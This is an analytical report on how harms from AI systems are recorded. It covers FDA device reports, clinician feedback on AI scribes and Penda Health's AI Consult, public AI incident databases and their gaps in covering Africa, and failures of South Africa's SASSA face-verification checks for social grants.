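The FDA calls the database MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. It usually has 30 days, or five if it must act to prevent a substantial risk to the public. Importers and facilities such as hospitals must also report some events. Doctors, patients and carers can report voluntarily, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. Each report names the device and its maker, gives dates, and classifies the event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. It also contains a written account of the event and the manufacturer's comments, according to *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

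Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI devices. Malfunctions made up 91% of the reports. A bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes had 319 reports and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor had 275, so two products accounted for 63% of the total. The four largest product types add up to 82% of the reports, so the paper's own breakdown doesn't support its claim that fewer than five devices account for over 98%. The paper gives a comparable figure of about 85% for devices without AI.

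The two products may have more reports simply because their manufacturers are careful to report problems or because many people use them, and MAUDE doesn't record how often anyone uses a device. A small number of reports doesn't show that a product is safe, either. A platform that sends patients' heart readings to hospital staff had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

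Many reports also lacked basic facts, and more often than reports on medical devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The paper's 73% figure may be an error, since its counts come to 65%. The missing location matters most for AI, because a device that works well in one hospital can do badly in another with different patients. Even the completed fields can mislead. Both reports classed as deaths concerned the glucose monitor, but in each case the user's spouse had told the company of the death, and nothing connected it to the device. One report classed as an injury concerned a patient whose heart analysis had wrongly come back clear, but the company traced the mistake to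 a human analyst.

The form is a poor fit for ordinary AI mistakes. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may have worked perfectly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Babic and colleagues imagine a clearly broken device that gives 80% to each of 100 patients when only 30 are ill. Ten of those patients would probably be enough to show the fault, because if 80% were right, the chance of finding three or fewer ill among ten would be below one in 1,000. But if ten doctors saw one patient each, none of them would have a malfunction to report, and MAUDE takes reports one event at a time. Doctors would have the same problem with a device that slowly got worse or worked less well for one ethnic group. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers also file quarterly updates on how their devices perform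 and where people use them.

Recalls offer a check on how much warning the reports give. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024. Only 14 of the 43, about a third, had a report in MAUDE. Another seven appeared in European safety notices, and 22 appeared in neither. Some of the recalls may have concerned faults that hurt nobody, and the researchers searched by product name, which can miss reports.

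### Doctors' comments on an AI scribe

It is unclear whether note-drafting AI scribes count as medical devices, so a hospital that wants to know about their mistakes has to ask its own staff. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed doctors' comments on a scribe called Abridge in a large American hospital system. The doctors could comment on any note inside the app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used Abridge in 50,123 consultations and left 467 comments, fewer than one per 100 consultations. All of the comments came from 55 doctors, and one doctor wrote 151 of them.

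The researchers removed 77 comments that seemed unrelated to safety and used software to group the other 390 by similarity. The largest group, with 72 comments, was about wrong names, doses or instructions for medicines. Other doctors complained that the scribe had invented conditions, attributed a relative's words to the patient, or left out discussions of surgical risks. A group of 67 comments on sleep medicine seemed to come mainly from one specialist.

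To see how much a few prolific doctors had shaped the results, the researchers repeated the analysis with at most ten comments from each doctor. Wrong medicines then accounted for 21 of 101 comments, so at least three doctors reported them. That is a good reason to check the scribe's medication lists. The true number of mistakes may be much higher, because a doctor who spots one may just correct the note without reporting it.

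One group of comments that the researchers filtered out was mostly praise, but it also contained complaints about transcription when an interpreter was present. A language model listed trouble with interpreters as a recurring theme when it summarised all the comments, but not when it summarised the comments that remained after filtering. This omission is unfortunate because patients who don't share a language with their doctor are among the least able to notice an error in their notes.

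The published analysis doesn't trace any comment to a change in Abridge's software. A vendor that collects comments itself can make that link. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) covers Hyperscribe, a scribe built into Canvas Medical's medical records system. Over about three months in 2025, clinicians left 107 comments, and the project team tied each one to an investigation and an outcome. In one case, engineers changed the scribe's instructions so that it would distinguish past from current medication orders. In another, the team decided that the software was working as designed and the clinician had expected something else. Because the vendor is judging its own product, a hospital should keep a copy of the comments.

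### Penda Health's AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, mostly staffed by clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship. In February 2024 it added a button to its medical records system. The button sent the details of a visit, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI model and returned advice. In January 2025 Penda replaced this with a version that checks each stage of a visit automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing. Penda calls both versions AI Consult.

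The two main ways for staff to report a problem were clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on AI Consult's advice and filing a patient safety report, which anyone at Penda has been able to do since 2020. The quality team reviews every safety report. Patients never saw the advice, so they could only report how they felt, usually when Penda phoned them eight days after the visit. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool fell outside its remit, so there was no obvious national office to report problems to.

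Four studies of AI Consult, all co-written by Penda staff, can be used to compare these reports with what physicians found when they read the records. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports click counts for the first version. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians examined a random sample of records from the same period. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) presents clicks and safety reports collected on the second version. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later randomised trial.

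| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, first version | About 23,400 ratings | 99.5% thumbs up |
| Physicians' review, first version | 1,469 records | Harmful advice in 115 (7.8%) |
| Clicks, second version | 19,493 ratings | 94.5% thumbs up |
| Staff safety reports, second version | 20,589 visits with AI Consult | 7 reports, none of harm caused by the advice |
| Physicians' review, second version | 1,000 red alerts | 42 (4.2%) unsafe or inappropriate |

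The checks all found that AI Consult rarely, if ever, caused serious harm. Follow-up on the 115 cases found no patient harmed as a result, and reviewers in the trial linked none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool. But the checks gave widely different estimates of how often its advice was bad.

In this case, unlike most, it is possible to calculate an upper limit on the reporting rate. The physicians reviewed only the longest of the tool's four kinds of answer, which clinicians requested about 11,400 times between February and October 2024. If 7.8% of those answers were harmful, there were about 890 harmful ones. Clinicians clicked thumbs-down about 120 times across all four kinds of answer, so even if every click had been on a harmful long answer, they would have flagged only 13% of them. This assumes that the reviewers were right and that the rate they found for July to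 September held for the other months.

The safety reports on the second version show a similar pattern. Of the seven from visits with AI Consult, three described cases where the tool failed to suggest a safer course: a peptic-ulcer misdiagnosis in a child, an unsuitable medicine early in pregnancy and a missed positive test for a stomach infection. In three more, the tool gave a warning that the clinician didn't see or didn't follow. One of these patients, an infant with low oxygen, died. In the seventh, the record contained too little information for the tool to give useful advice.

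Korom and colleagues also had 108 physicians rate 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. Their results imply treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. AI Consult therefore seems to have reduced errors, but many remained, and staff filed seven reports. OpenAI funded the study and chose the physicians. The later trial found no significant reduction in treatment failures, which affected about 2% of patients in both groups.

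Penda could act on much of what staff told it because it wrote AI Consult's instructions. After clinicians complained, Penda stopped the tool from asking for tests that the clinics didn't have. Penda's staff found other faults only by sitting in on consultations, where they saw that slow software was delivering advice too late to use.

### Mistakes that look like good advice

Some of the errors the physicians found in the first version would have been obvious to any user. For example, AI Consult once read "FGC", which a clinician had typed to mean "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". The harmful advice was usually more plausible. It most often involved an unsuitable medicine (54 cases) or left out an important alternative diagnosis (37 cases).

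The researchers reviewed the 37 cases with major safety concerns and found that most were omissions. Typically, the clinician had already chosen the wrong test or treatment and AI Consult had endorsed it. A clinician whose choice is endorsed has no reason to complain and may well click thumbs up. Following bad advice often meant leaving the plan unchanged, which probably partly explains why clinicians' final notes contained 58% of the harmful recommendations, while useful advice reduced only 22% of the risks in their first drafts.

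In the second version, an omission can appear as a green tick. Korom and colleagues found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the final treatment signal was green, compared with 68% where it was red, so the signals were informative. But people don't usually report a missing warning unless something goes badly wrong afterwards.

Patients are unlikely to catch these errors either. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients who expect an antibiotic may be pleased to get one they don't need. A clinic that relied on patients' complaints could therefore rate inappropriate prescribing above appropriate prescribing.

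### Reading a sample of the records

A random sample of records can include mistakes that nobody noticed, and its known size makes it possible to estimate how often harm occurs. *From model failure to system harm* concludes that no such estimate exists for medical AI, so even a rough one would be valuable. Harm in ordinary care is also underreported. Official reports omit more than 95% of the adverse events documented in American medical records, according to *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*.

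The result depends heavily on who reads the records. Early in 2024, Penda's own quality team scored 99 randomly chosen answers from the first version and rated none as harmful. If the true rate had been 7.8%, there would have been about a one in 3,000 chance of that, so the team must have been applying a more lenient standard than the later panel or looking at better answers. The panel's result also depended heavily on one reviewer, who raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. In the study by Korom and colleagues, two physicians who read the same visit agreed on whether it contained a treatment error only slightly more often than chance (0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two readers per record, with a third to settle disputes, would be a sensible minimum.

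The trial's reviewers looked only at red alerts, so they could judge the warnings that AI Consult gave but not the ones it failed to give. Half of the records sampled for review should probably come from visits that ended in green.

Physicians' time is the main expense. When OpenAI's models used the same rating form, their ratings matched the physicians' slightly more often than the physicians' ratings matched each other's, so a clinic could have a model read every record and physicians review only the doubtful ones. However, a model from the same company may miss the same errors as the tool, and neither can detect a symptom that the clinician never wrote down. Phoning patients helps find such symptoms. The trial's staff called on days 3 and 14, kept trying people they hadn't reached, and lost touch with only 90 of about 9,700. Penda's routine calls had reached about 39% of patients.

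*First, do NOHARM* (2025) points out that samples are weak at detecting severe failures when these are rare. Suppose AI Consult made a life-threatening mistake once in 10,000 consultations. Clinicians used it in 36,670 consultations during the three months that the physicians reviewed, so there would have been three or four such mistakes, but a random sample of 1,469 would have had only a 14% chance of including one. Staff are much more likely to report a death or a collapse than a doubtful prescription. The infant's death reached Penda's quality team through a staff report. AI Consult had correctly advised giving oxygen, but clinicians' screens did not reliably show the red alerts at that early stage of the rollout. A reviewer who judged only the advice would have found nothing wrong.

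## Public databases of AI incidents

People outside an organization usually learn that its AI tool is faulty only when somebody makes the case public. Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, let an AI scribe take notes at her first appointment with a urologist, and it falsely recorded that she took illegal drugs. The ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, ran the story in August 2026, and by late September it was Incident 1695 in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI. Such archives are open to everybody and cover every kind of AI system and, in principle, every country. But most of their entries began as news stories, so they contain few harms that journalists never heard about.

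### How the trackers choose their entries

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors review each one. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five criteria for an incident. A report must describe a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and harm or near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience. It must also have adequate evidence, and the harm must be one that probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI. A chatbot outage doesn't qualify unless it did real damage, however many people complain. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, there is usually no incident.

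At least one source has to support the date, the system, what went wrong and the harm. Editors prefer court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures, followed by independent journalism, then local or specialist outlets. First-hand social media posts rank last, for cases with no other direct evidence. The editors don't investigate whether an allegation is true, which is why many of their titles contain the word "reportedly".

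The editors handle duplicates by recording reports, such as articles and court filings, separately from the incidents they describe. If a lawsuit follows months later, the editors attach it to the same incident. A new event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm can be recorded as a "variant" of the earlier incident. The newest incident number in late September 2026 was 1697, but the true total is slightly lower if editors have retired the numbers of duplicates.

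AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, also accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publishing. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that it had 905 entries in May 2024, compared with 657 in the AI Incident Database. It is larger partly because it includes controversies, such as Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images. It counts an event as an incident only if the event has become public, and each entry has a field for the media coverage that triggered it. The two databases had only six data fields in common, which makes it hard to combine them or to find events that appear in both.

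The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead of submissions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes these steps:

1. Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same event and passes on the events that involve AI.
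2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the others as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event matches any of them.

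The OECD does not independently verify the stories. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become separate entries, a serious weakness when a death leads to a lawsuit a year later. The OECD has been developing a form for public submissions and, according to its *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, has already chosen 29 items of information to collect about each incident, seven of them mandatory.

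In mid-September 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 17,000 entries, ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Many of them describe no harm. Of 16 entries from the first half of that month, eight were hazards, and four of those only reported opinions: a bank chief's warning about job losses, a central banker's warning about AI in finance, a forum in Beijing and an argument about Bitcoin. Two other entries, dated a day apart, appear to cover the same Anthropic disclosures about misuse of Claude. Another combined a security breach at OpenAI with an unrelated copyright lawsuit.

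The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that uses reports from the AI Incident Database instead of collecting its own. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that a language model has classified 1,600 of the database's entries, and directs people with new incidents to the database's form. The model rates each incident from negligible to catastrophic on 13 types of harm. According to the initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, rating incidents one at a time misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

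| Tracker | Who can submit | What gets an entry | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | A specific harm or near harm with adequate public evidence | About 1,700 (September 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Anyone | An incident or controversy that has become public | 905 (May 2024) |
| OECD monitor | Software gathers news; public form in development | Incidents and hazards in the news, unverified | About 17,000 (September 2026) |
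| MIT tracker | Refers people to the AI Incident Database | Incidents from that database | 1,600 |

The classifications need checking too. For the pilot study in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately read the reports on ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they settled their differences, several models agreed with the result at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. That standard is easy to meet because the settled ratings contain less random error than either expert's, so a model no better than one expert would probably reach it. On the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act, four of the eight models did worse than chance until the team rewrote the instructions, which it tested on the same ten incidents. The team plans a larger study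 with incidents held back for testing.

### What reliance on the press leaves out

Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language stories to be overrepresented in their database. They expect too few entries on harms to marginalised groups and harms inside private organisations. A loan applicant wrongly rejected by a bank's software may not know that software was involved, and a newspaper would be unlikely to cover a single rejection.

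As of May 2024, the eight news sites that had supplied the most reports were all American or British, led by the Guardian, The Verge and the New York Times. Although anyone can submit, four named people had submitted about half of the incidents, including 23% by Atherton alone. In AIAAIC, 47% of the entries were from the United States.

Press coverage of the databases can make a count look like stronger evidence than it is. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline credited a "study" with finding that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

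The database grew from 657 incidents in May 2024 to about 1,200 in October 2025 and 1,700 in September 2026. This growth doesn't prove that harm has risen, because the count also depends on how many incidents are reported and on the editors' workload. The overlap between two trackers wouldn't give a reliable estimate of the missing cases, unlike the overlap between lists of victims in Guatemala, because the trackers draw on the same news.

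### Africa's share of the records

African countries accounted for an average of about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD monitor between February 2020 and July 2026, and about 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database. Most of these African incidents were deepfakes, scams and other harms involving information. The figures come from *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026), a post on the AI Incident Database's blog. The OECD figure is close to the African region's 1.1% share of the drug-safety reports in VigiBase.

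Iradukunda argues that the databases can only include harms that become public, and that monitoring of AI harms in Africa is severely underdeveloped. She doesn't blame the databases, since the AI Incident Database's editors already search African news sites and fact-checking services. Without monitoring, harms that are spread thinly or happen inside institutions are hard to find. A fake video of a president is easy to find, which would explain why deepfakes and scams dominate the African records.

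Whether 4.2% is low depends on how much exposure to AI Africa has. The continent has more than 1.5 billion people, about 18% of the world's population, but Iradukunda says only that its use of AI is growing. Without a figure, the best available test is to see what different shares of exposure would imply. If AI did harm at the same rate everywhere, Africa's reporting rate relative to the rest of the world would be

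relative reporting rate = [s ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ [e ÷ (1 − e)]

where s is Africa's share of the records and e is its share of the world's exposure.

| Africa's share of exposure | From the OECD's 1.3% | From the AI Incident Database's 4.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.65 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| 18% (its share of population) | 0.06 | 0.20 |

If Africa had 5% of the world's exposure, the AI Incident Database would cover it almost as completely as elsewhere, but the OECD monitor would be missing three-quarters of the African incidents it would record with equal coverage. Africa's share of incidents in the OECD monitor looks too low on almost any assumption about exposure, while its share in the AI Incident Database could be about right or much too low. Surveys of AI use would only partly settle the question, because people can be victims of deepfake scams without using AI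 themselves. For scams, the number of people with phones and social media accounts would be a better measure of exposure.

Her explanation for the kinds of harm on record is weaker. Systems that generate images, voices or video account for about half of all incidents in the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's classification. Journalists can easily find deepfakes in rich countries too, so a large share of them on the African list isn't by itself evidence of poor monitoring there. Some entries on that list aren't about deepfakes, including one about access to social grants in South Africa.

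Some harms become public locally but don't reach the databases. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) recounts noticing reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo, then reading back through the local coverage and adding the older cases he found. Kosovo has fewer than two million people, but at least 15 of the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026 came from there. That 10% share is more than twice the average for Africa as a whole. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of harm, but they show how much one person can find by reading the local press. The same could be tried for Senegal or Tanzania at little cost, ideally by someone who reads the languages.

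### Estimating exposure separately from harm

Two papers from 2026 propose ways to learn from these counts without taking them at face value. McGregor, who helped write the editors' guide, is a co-author of both. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, first specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then estimate total harm and total exposure in two periods and compare how fast each has changed.

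| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

One recommendation is to give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Giving no estimate is probably right for AI harm in most African countries at present.

Their main example concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. In how many of these conversations each year does the chatbot encourage the user, or fail to discourage them? They worked it out as follows:

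1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, about 18% of them in the United States, and roughly 75% of the traffic to such services. That gives 140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75, or about 34 million Americans using any chatbot each week. By December 2025, the same method gives 243 million.
2. Applying OpenAI's weekly figure for conversations with signs of suicidal planning, 0.15% of users, to every chatbot gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, which is the exposure.
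3. From OpenAI's tests of its models, they took the share of bad responses to be 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.
4. Harm therefore rose by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3. Harm per conversation fell from 60% (2.4 ÷ 4) to 33% (4 ÷ 12).

The result is "mitigating", meaning that each conversation became safer, but more conversations went badly because so many more took place. To allow for error, the researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and simulated the outcome many times. The result was "mitigating" in 58.6% of the simulations, "escalating" in 9.8%, and unclear in the rest.

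The example is useful mainly as a demonstration. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's share of bad responses, so dividing harm by exposure gives back that share. The fall from 60% to 33% is a change in the average of the company's own test scores, weighted by the number of users. Because those tests used unusually difficult conversations, 60% is probably much too high for ordinary ones, and so is the total of 2.4 million.

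Annual totals also don't show how harm changed during 2025. Under the same assumptions, the number of harmful conversations would have peaked at more than 600,000 in July and dropped to about 130,000 in December, after OpenAI had changed its models. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period. A regulator who saw only that harm had risen by 70% might have tightened the rules even though the number of harmful conversations had fallen by about four-fifths since July.

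The incident databases contributed almost nothing to this estimate. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD monitor had eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general warnings, only one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025. The databases do provide a minimum, and their details helped the researchers frame the question.

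The method works worst for deliberate harm, because attackers don't publish how many people they target. When Mengesha and colleagues tried it on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, both results were "unclassifiable". Deepfakes and scams make up a large share of the incidents recorded in Africa, so the method would help least there, where data are already scarce.

### Tracking harm in phases

Abraham and colleagues borrow from public health, where officials had to act during the COVID-19 pandemic before they had reliable case numbers. They sort each class of AI harm into one of six phases:

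1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, which may only mean that nobody has looked.
2. Rare occurrence: cases appear now and then.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: cases grow faster than use of the technology.
4. Endemic, unmitigated: cases settle at a high level, and countermeasures haven't reduced them.
5. Endemic, mitigated: cases continue, but they are fewer or less severe for the amount of use.
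6. Rare, mitigated: controls work, and cases are few and mild.

Each phase has a suggested response, ranging from watching for early cases to mandatory reporting and audits. A country with no entries in any database would be better labeled "first phase" than "zero."

The researchers tested whether the AI Incident Database could reveal the phase of self-driving car accidents. California provides an unusually good comparison, because companies that test such cars there must report collisions within ten days and publish the miles they have driven. Using the same rules, the researchers assigned a phase to each of 85 months twice, once from the database and once from California's reports. The two agreed in 15.3% of the months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure that removes agreement due to chance, was

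κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

which is close to zero. In 46 of the months, the database had no incident at all, although California had at least one collision every month. Some of the mismatch arises because the database also covers crashes elsewhere and cars that a human driver was supervising. But the comparison is still the best direct evidence of how poorly press-based records follow the course of a harm, and it comes from a rich, English-speaking state with intense media interest in the technology.

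Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should choose the phase, using the data as one input. To show how, they read the incident reports for clues and identify Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's departure after an accident in October 2023. These events match important changes in the risk, but the researchers picked them themselves after seeing California's figures. A fairer test would give the reports to a panel that hasn't seen those figures.

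The researchers also tried the method on 296 deepfake incidents, for which no official count exists. They estimated exposure from the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, given to eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, and adjusted for publicity using Google searches for "deepfake". The adjusted risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents did, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. Their full six-phase rules put the risk in the mitigated phase, but they overrode the rules and called it endemic and unmitigated because no measure had been shown to reduce it for long. That judgment is reasonable, but another panel could have decided differently.

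### Forms for people who were harmed

The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), an American group that campaigns against biased algorithms, collects reports from the public through its *Harm Report* form. People can describe good and bad experiences with AI, skip any question, and ask AJL to delete their data. AJL promises anyone who believes AI has harmed them a reply within 48 hours on weekdays and 72 at weekends. It wants to use the reports to hold companies accountable and strengthen its advocacy.

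Digital Rights Watch, an Australian group, opened a similar form in March 2026. Its *AI Harms Register* (2026) asks Australians harmed by AI tools to come forward so that their accounts can help the group campaign for more protection. Its examples of harm include suicides in which chatbots played a part and apps that create fake nude images.

These forms don't require a public source and can collect reports of harms that no newspaper has covered. But they mostly reach people who already know the group and suspect that AI was involved. Neither group's form page shows the cases received, how many there were, or any developer's reply. The AI Incident Database does record responses, such as a company suspending a system or paying a refund.

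AJL and Digital Rights Watch could publish a count of reports every few months, by type of system and type of harm, without identifying anyone. They could also help people who want a public record to write an account that the AI Incident Database would accept. Some people would have good reasons not to go public. Someone who still works for the company whose software misjudged her might tell a campaign group in confidence but never put her name to a public post.

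## Facial checks on social grants in South Africa

*Incident 1606* (2026), one of the African entries in the AI Incident Database, concerns an online face check for people who live on welfare payments. It draws on two news stories and a statement from the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA), which pays the grants. Many of the people who failed the check complained, and their complaints reached journalists and parliament. No one has published a figure for how many eligible people lost money because of the check.

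### What the check does

SASSA first used face checks on the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 (roughly US$20) a month to adults with almost no income. From March 2024, it required the checks for recipients whose accounts it had flagged for possible fraud. Daily Maverick (2024) reported that these recipients had to photograph themselves, and software compared the photos with those in government databases. They needed a smartphone and a smart ID, the plastic card that is replacing South Africa's green identity book.

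In 2026 SASSA extended face checks to its other grants, which go mainly to older people, people with disabilities and children's carers. GroundUp's *New SASSA system piloted in Bellville office* gives the reason. Families report some deaths late or never to the Department of Home Affairs, which keeps the population register, so SASSA had gone on paying people who had died. Its eLife Certification portal, which opened on 30 March 2026, is meant to confirm that a recipient is alive:

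1. The recipient logs in and enters a one-time pin.
2. They take a selfie.
3. The system compares the selfie with their record at Home Affairs.
4. If the check fails, they have to go to a SASSA office and give their fingerprints.

Face-matching software typically turns two photographs into lists of numbers, scores how similar the lists are, and accepts the person if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more genuine recipients. SASSA pays these grants to 18.8 million people, so if everyone used the portal once and it wrongly rejected 1% of them, 188,000 people would have to go to an office.

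Eligible people can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with their faces. Francke (2026), in *Sassa eLife Certification portal*, described complaints that the news site IOL had received from all over the country. Together with SASSA's replies, they suggest at least four kinds of fault:

| Fault | Example | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The login or pin fails | The portal told a pensioner that a pin was wrong | SASSA or its contractor |
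| The link to Home Affairs is down | The same pensioner read that the department was unavailable | Home Affairs and SASSA |
| The recipient has only a green identity book | SASSA named these books as a problem | Home Affairs, by issuing a smart ID |
| The software scores a genuine face too low | Possibly a retired couple whose selfies failed 22 times | Whoever sets the threshold, or the supplier of the model |

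The recipient sees much the same thing in each case, a page they can't get past. But if each of the couple's 22 attempts had had an even chance of working, the chance of all 22 failing would have been about one in four million. Something lasting must have been blocking them, so trying again was probably pointless.

SASSA's spokesperson replied that the portal worked. By 16 April, 13,644 of the 15,499 people who had used the online verification services had passed, or 88%. The other 1,855 could account for many complaints to newsrooms, so the agency and the people complaining could both have been right. But 88% is a poor guide to how well the portal would work for all recipients. Fewer than one in a thousand had tried it, probably those most comfortable online, and SASSA may not have counted people who couldn't log in. The 1,855 may also include people whose faces the software never compared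 because Home Affairs was offline.

### What a rejected person must do

According to The Citizen's *The review of Sassa grants is aimed at ensuring only eligible beneficiaries*, SASSA gives people a month to respond to a review, then warns them that it will suspend the grant, then sends a final notice before cancelling it. The process takes 90 days, and people who come forward in time can have the grant restored.

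SASSA's local offices are struggling to cope. explain.co.za cited reports that by December 2025 SASSA had filled fewer than half of the permanent posts in these offices. Metelerkamp (2026), in *Sassa grant reviews strand vulnerable South Africans in systemic chaos*, interviewed people at offices in four provinces. Some had arrived before four in the morning, and system failures had stopped work for hours. Most of the people interviewed had lost their grants for other reasons, such as suspected income or an unanswered notice, but people whom the face check rejects have to join the same queues.

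Getting a grant unblocked can cost more than a month's payment. GroundUp's *Social grants go unpaid as beneficiaries struggle with SASSA’s system* describes a woman in Eldorado Park, Johannesburg, who needed a smart ID to take the earlier face check. She paid R460, including R320 for taxis and R140 for the card, to unblock a grant of R370 a month. SASSA blocked her again in May 2025, and she turned to a loan shark.

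### How the failures became known

SASSA had almost two years of warnings before it opened the eLife portal. In June 2024, the campaign group #PayTheGrants had hundreds of complaints about the earlier check. It told SASSA about the problem but had received no response when GroundUp published *SASSA’s new ID verification process sparks alarm*. In October, a SASSA spokesperson said in allAfrica's *SASSA blames the Home Affairs online system* that the verification links mainly failed when Home Affairs' system was down. A 26-year-old woman in the Eastern Cape had been waiting for her link since June.

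By January 2025 the whole verification system was offline. In a parliamentary statement, Bridget Masango, chair of the social development committee, asked the minister to restore it. SASSA had reportedly suspended 100,550 payments in the Eastern Cape, and without the system it was unclear how many of those recipients were committing fraud. *MPs not impressed with new SASSA verification process* (Damons, 2025) reports that in June activists told GroundUp they were getting dozens of complaints a week, and Masango spoke of "floods" of messages from recipients. Damons adds that SASSA was unlikely to drop the checks because the National Treasury had made stronger biometric systems a condition of the agency's budget and could withhold money if it fell short.

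The same fault returned with the eLife portal. On 10 April 2026, eleven days after the launch, SASSA acknowledged "system glitches" in a statement quoted by CCE Online News and blamed its connections to other departments. It apologised and said it had solved the problem, but on 23 April people were still telling IOL that they couldn't get through.

Members of parliament took up the complaints in May. Weekend Argus (2026) quoted Masango's warning that the checks could cause hardship to deserving people, most of them older. Paulnita Marais, another member of the committee, said that more and more people were writing to MPs by email, WhatsApp and SMS, according to Now in SA's *SASSA June 2026 old age and child grants* (2026). SAnews' *Government targets 350 000 social grant reviews to safeguard system* (2026) reported that Dina Pule, the new minister of social development, said in July that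 she had received complaints about long queues within days of taking office. The government recruited more than 1,000 contract workers for the offices. The extra staff help, but they don't fix the fault in the face-check software, which had reached the minister as a staffing problem.

The AI Incident Database added its entry on 24 July, nearly four months after the portal opened, so anyone relying on it for early warning would have been well behind the local press. A month later Black Sash, a human rights group, told Metelerkamp that SASSA's biometric system, website and call centres were unreliable.

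### What the 67,868 counts

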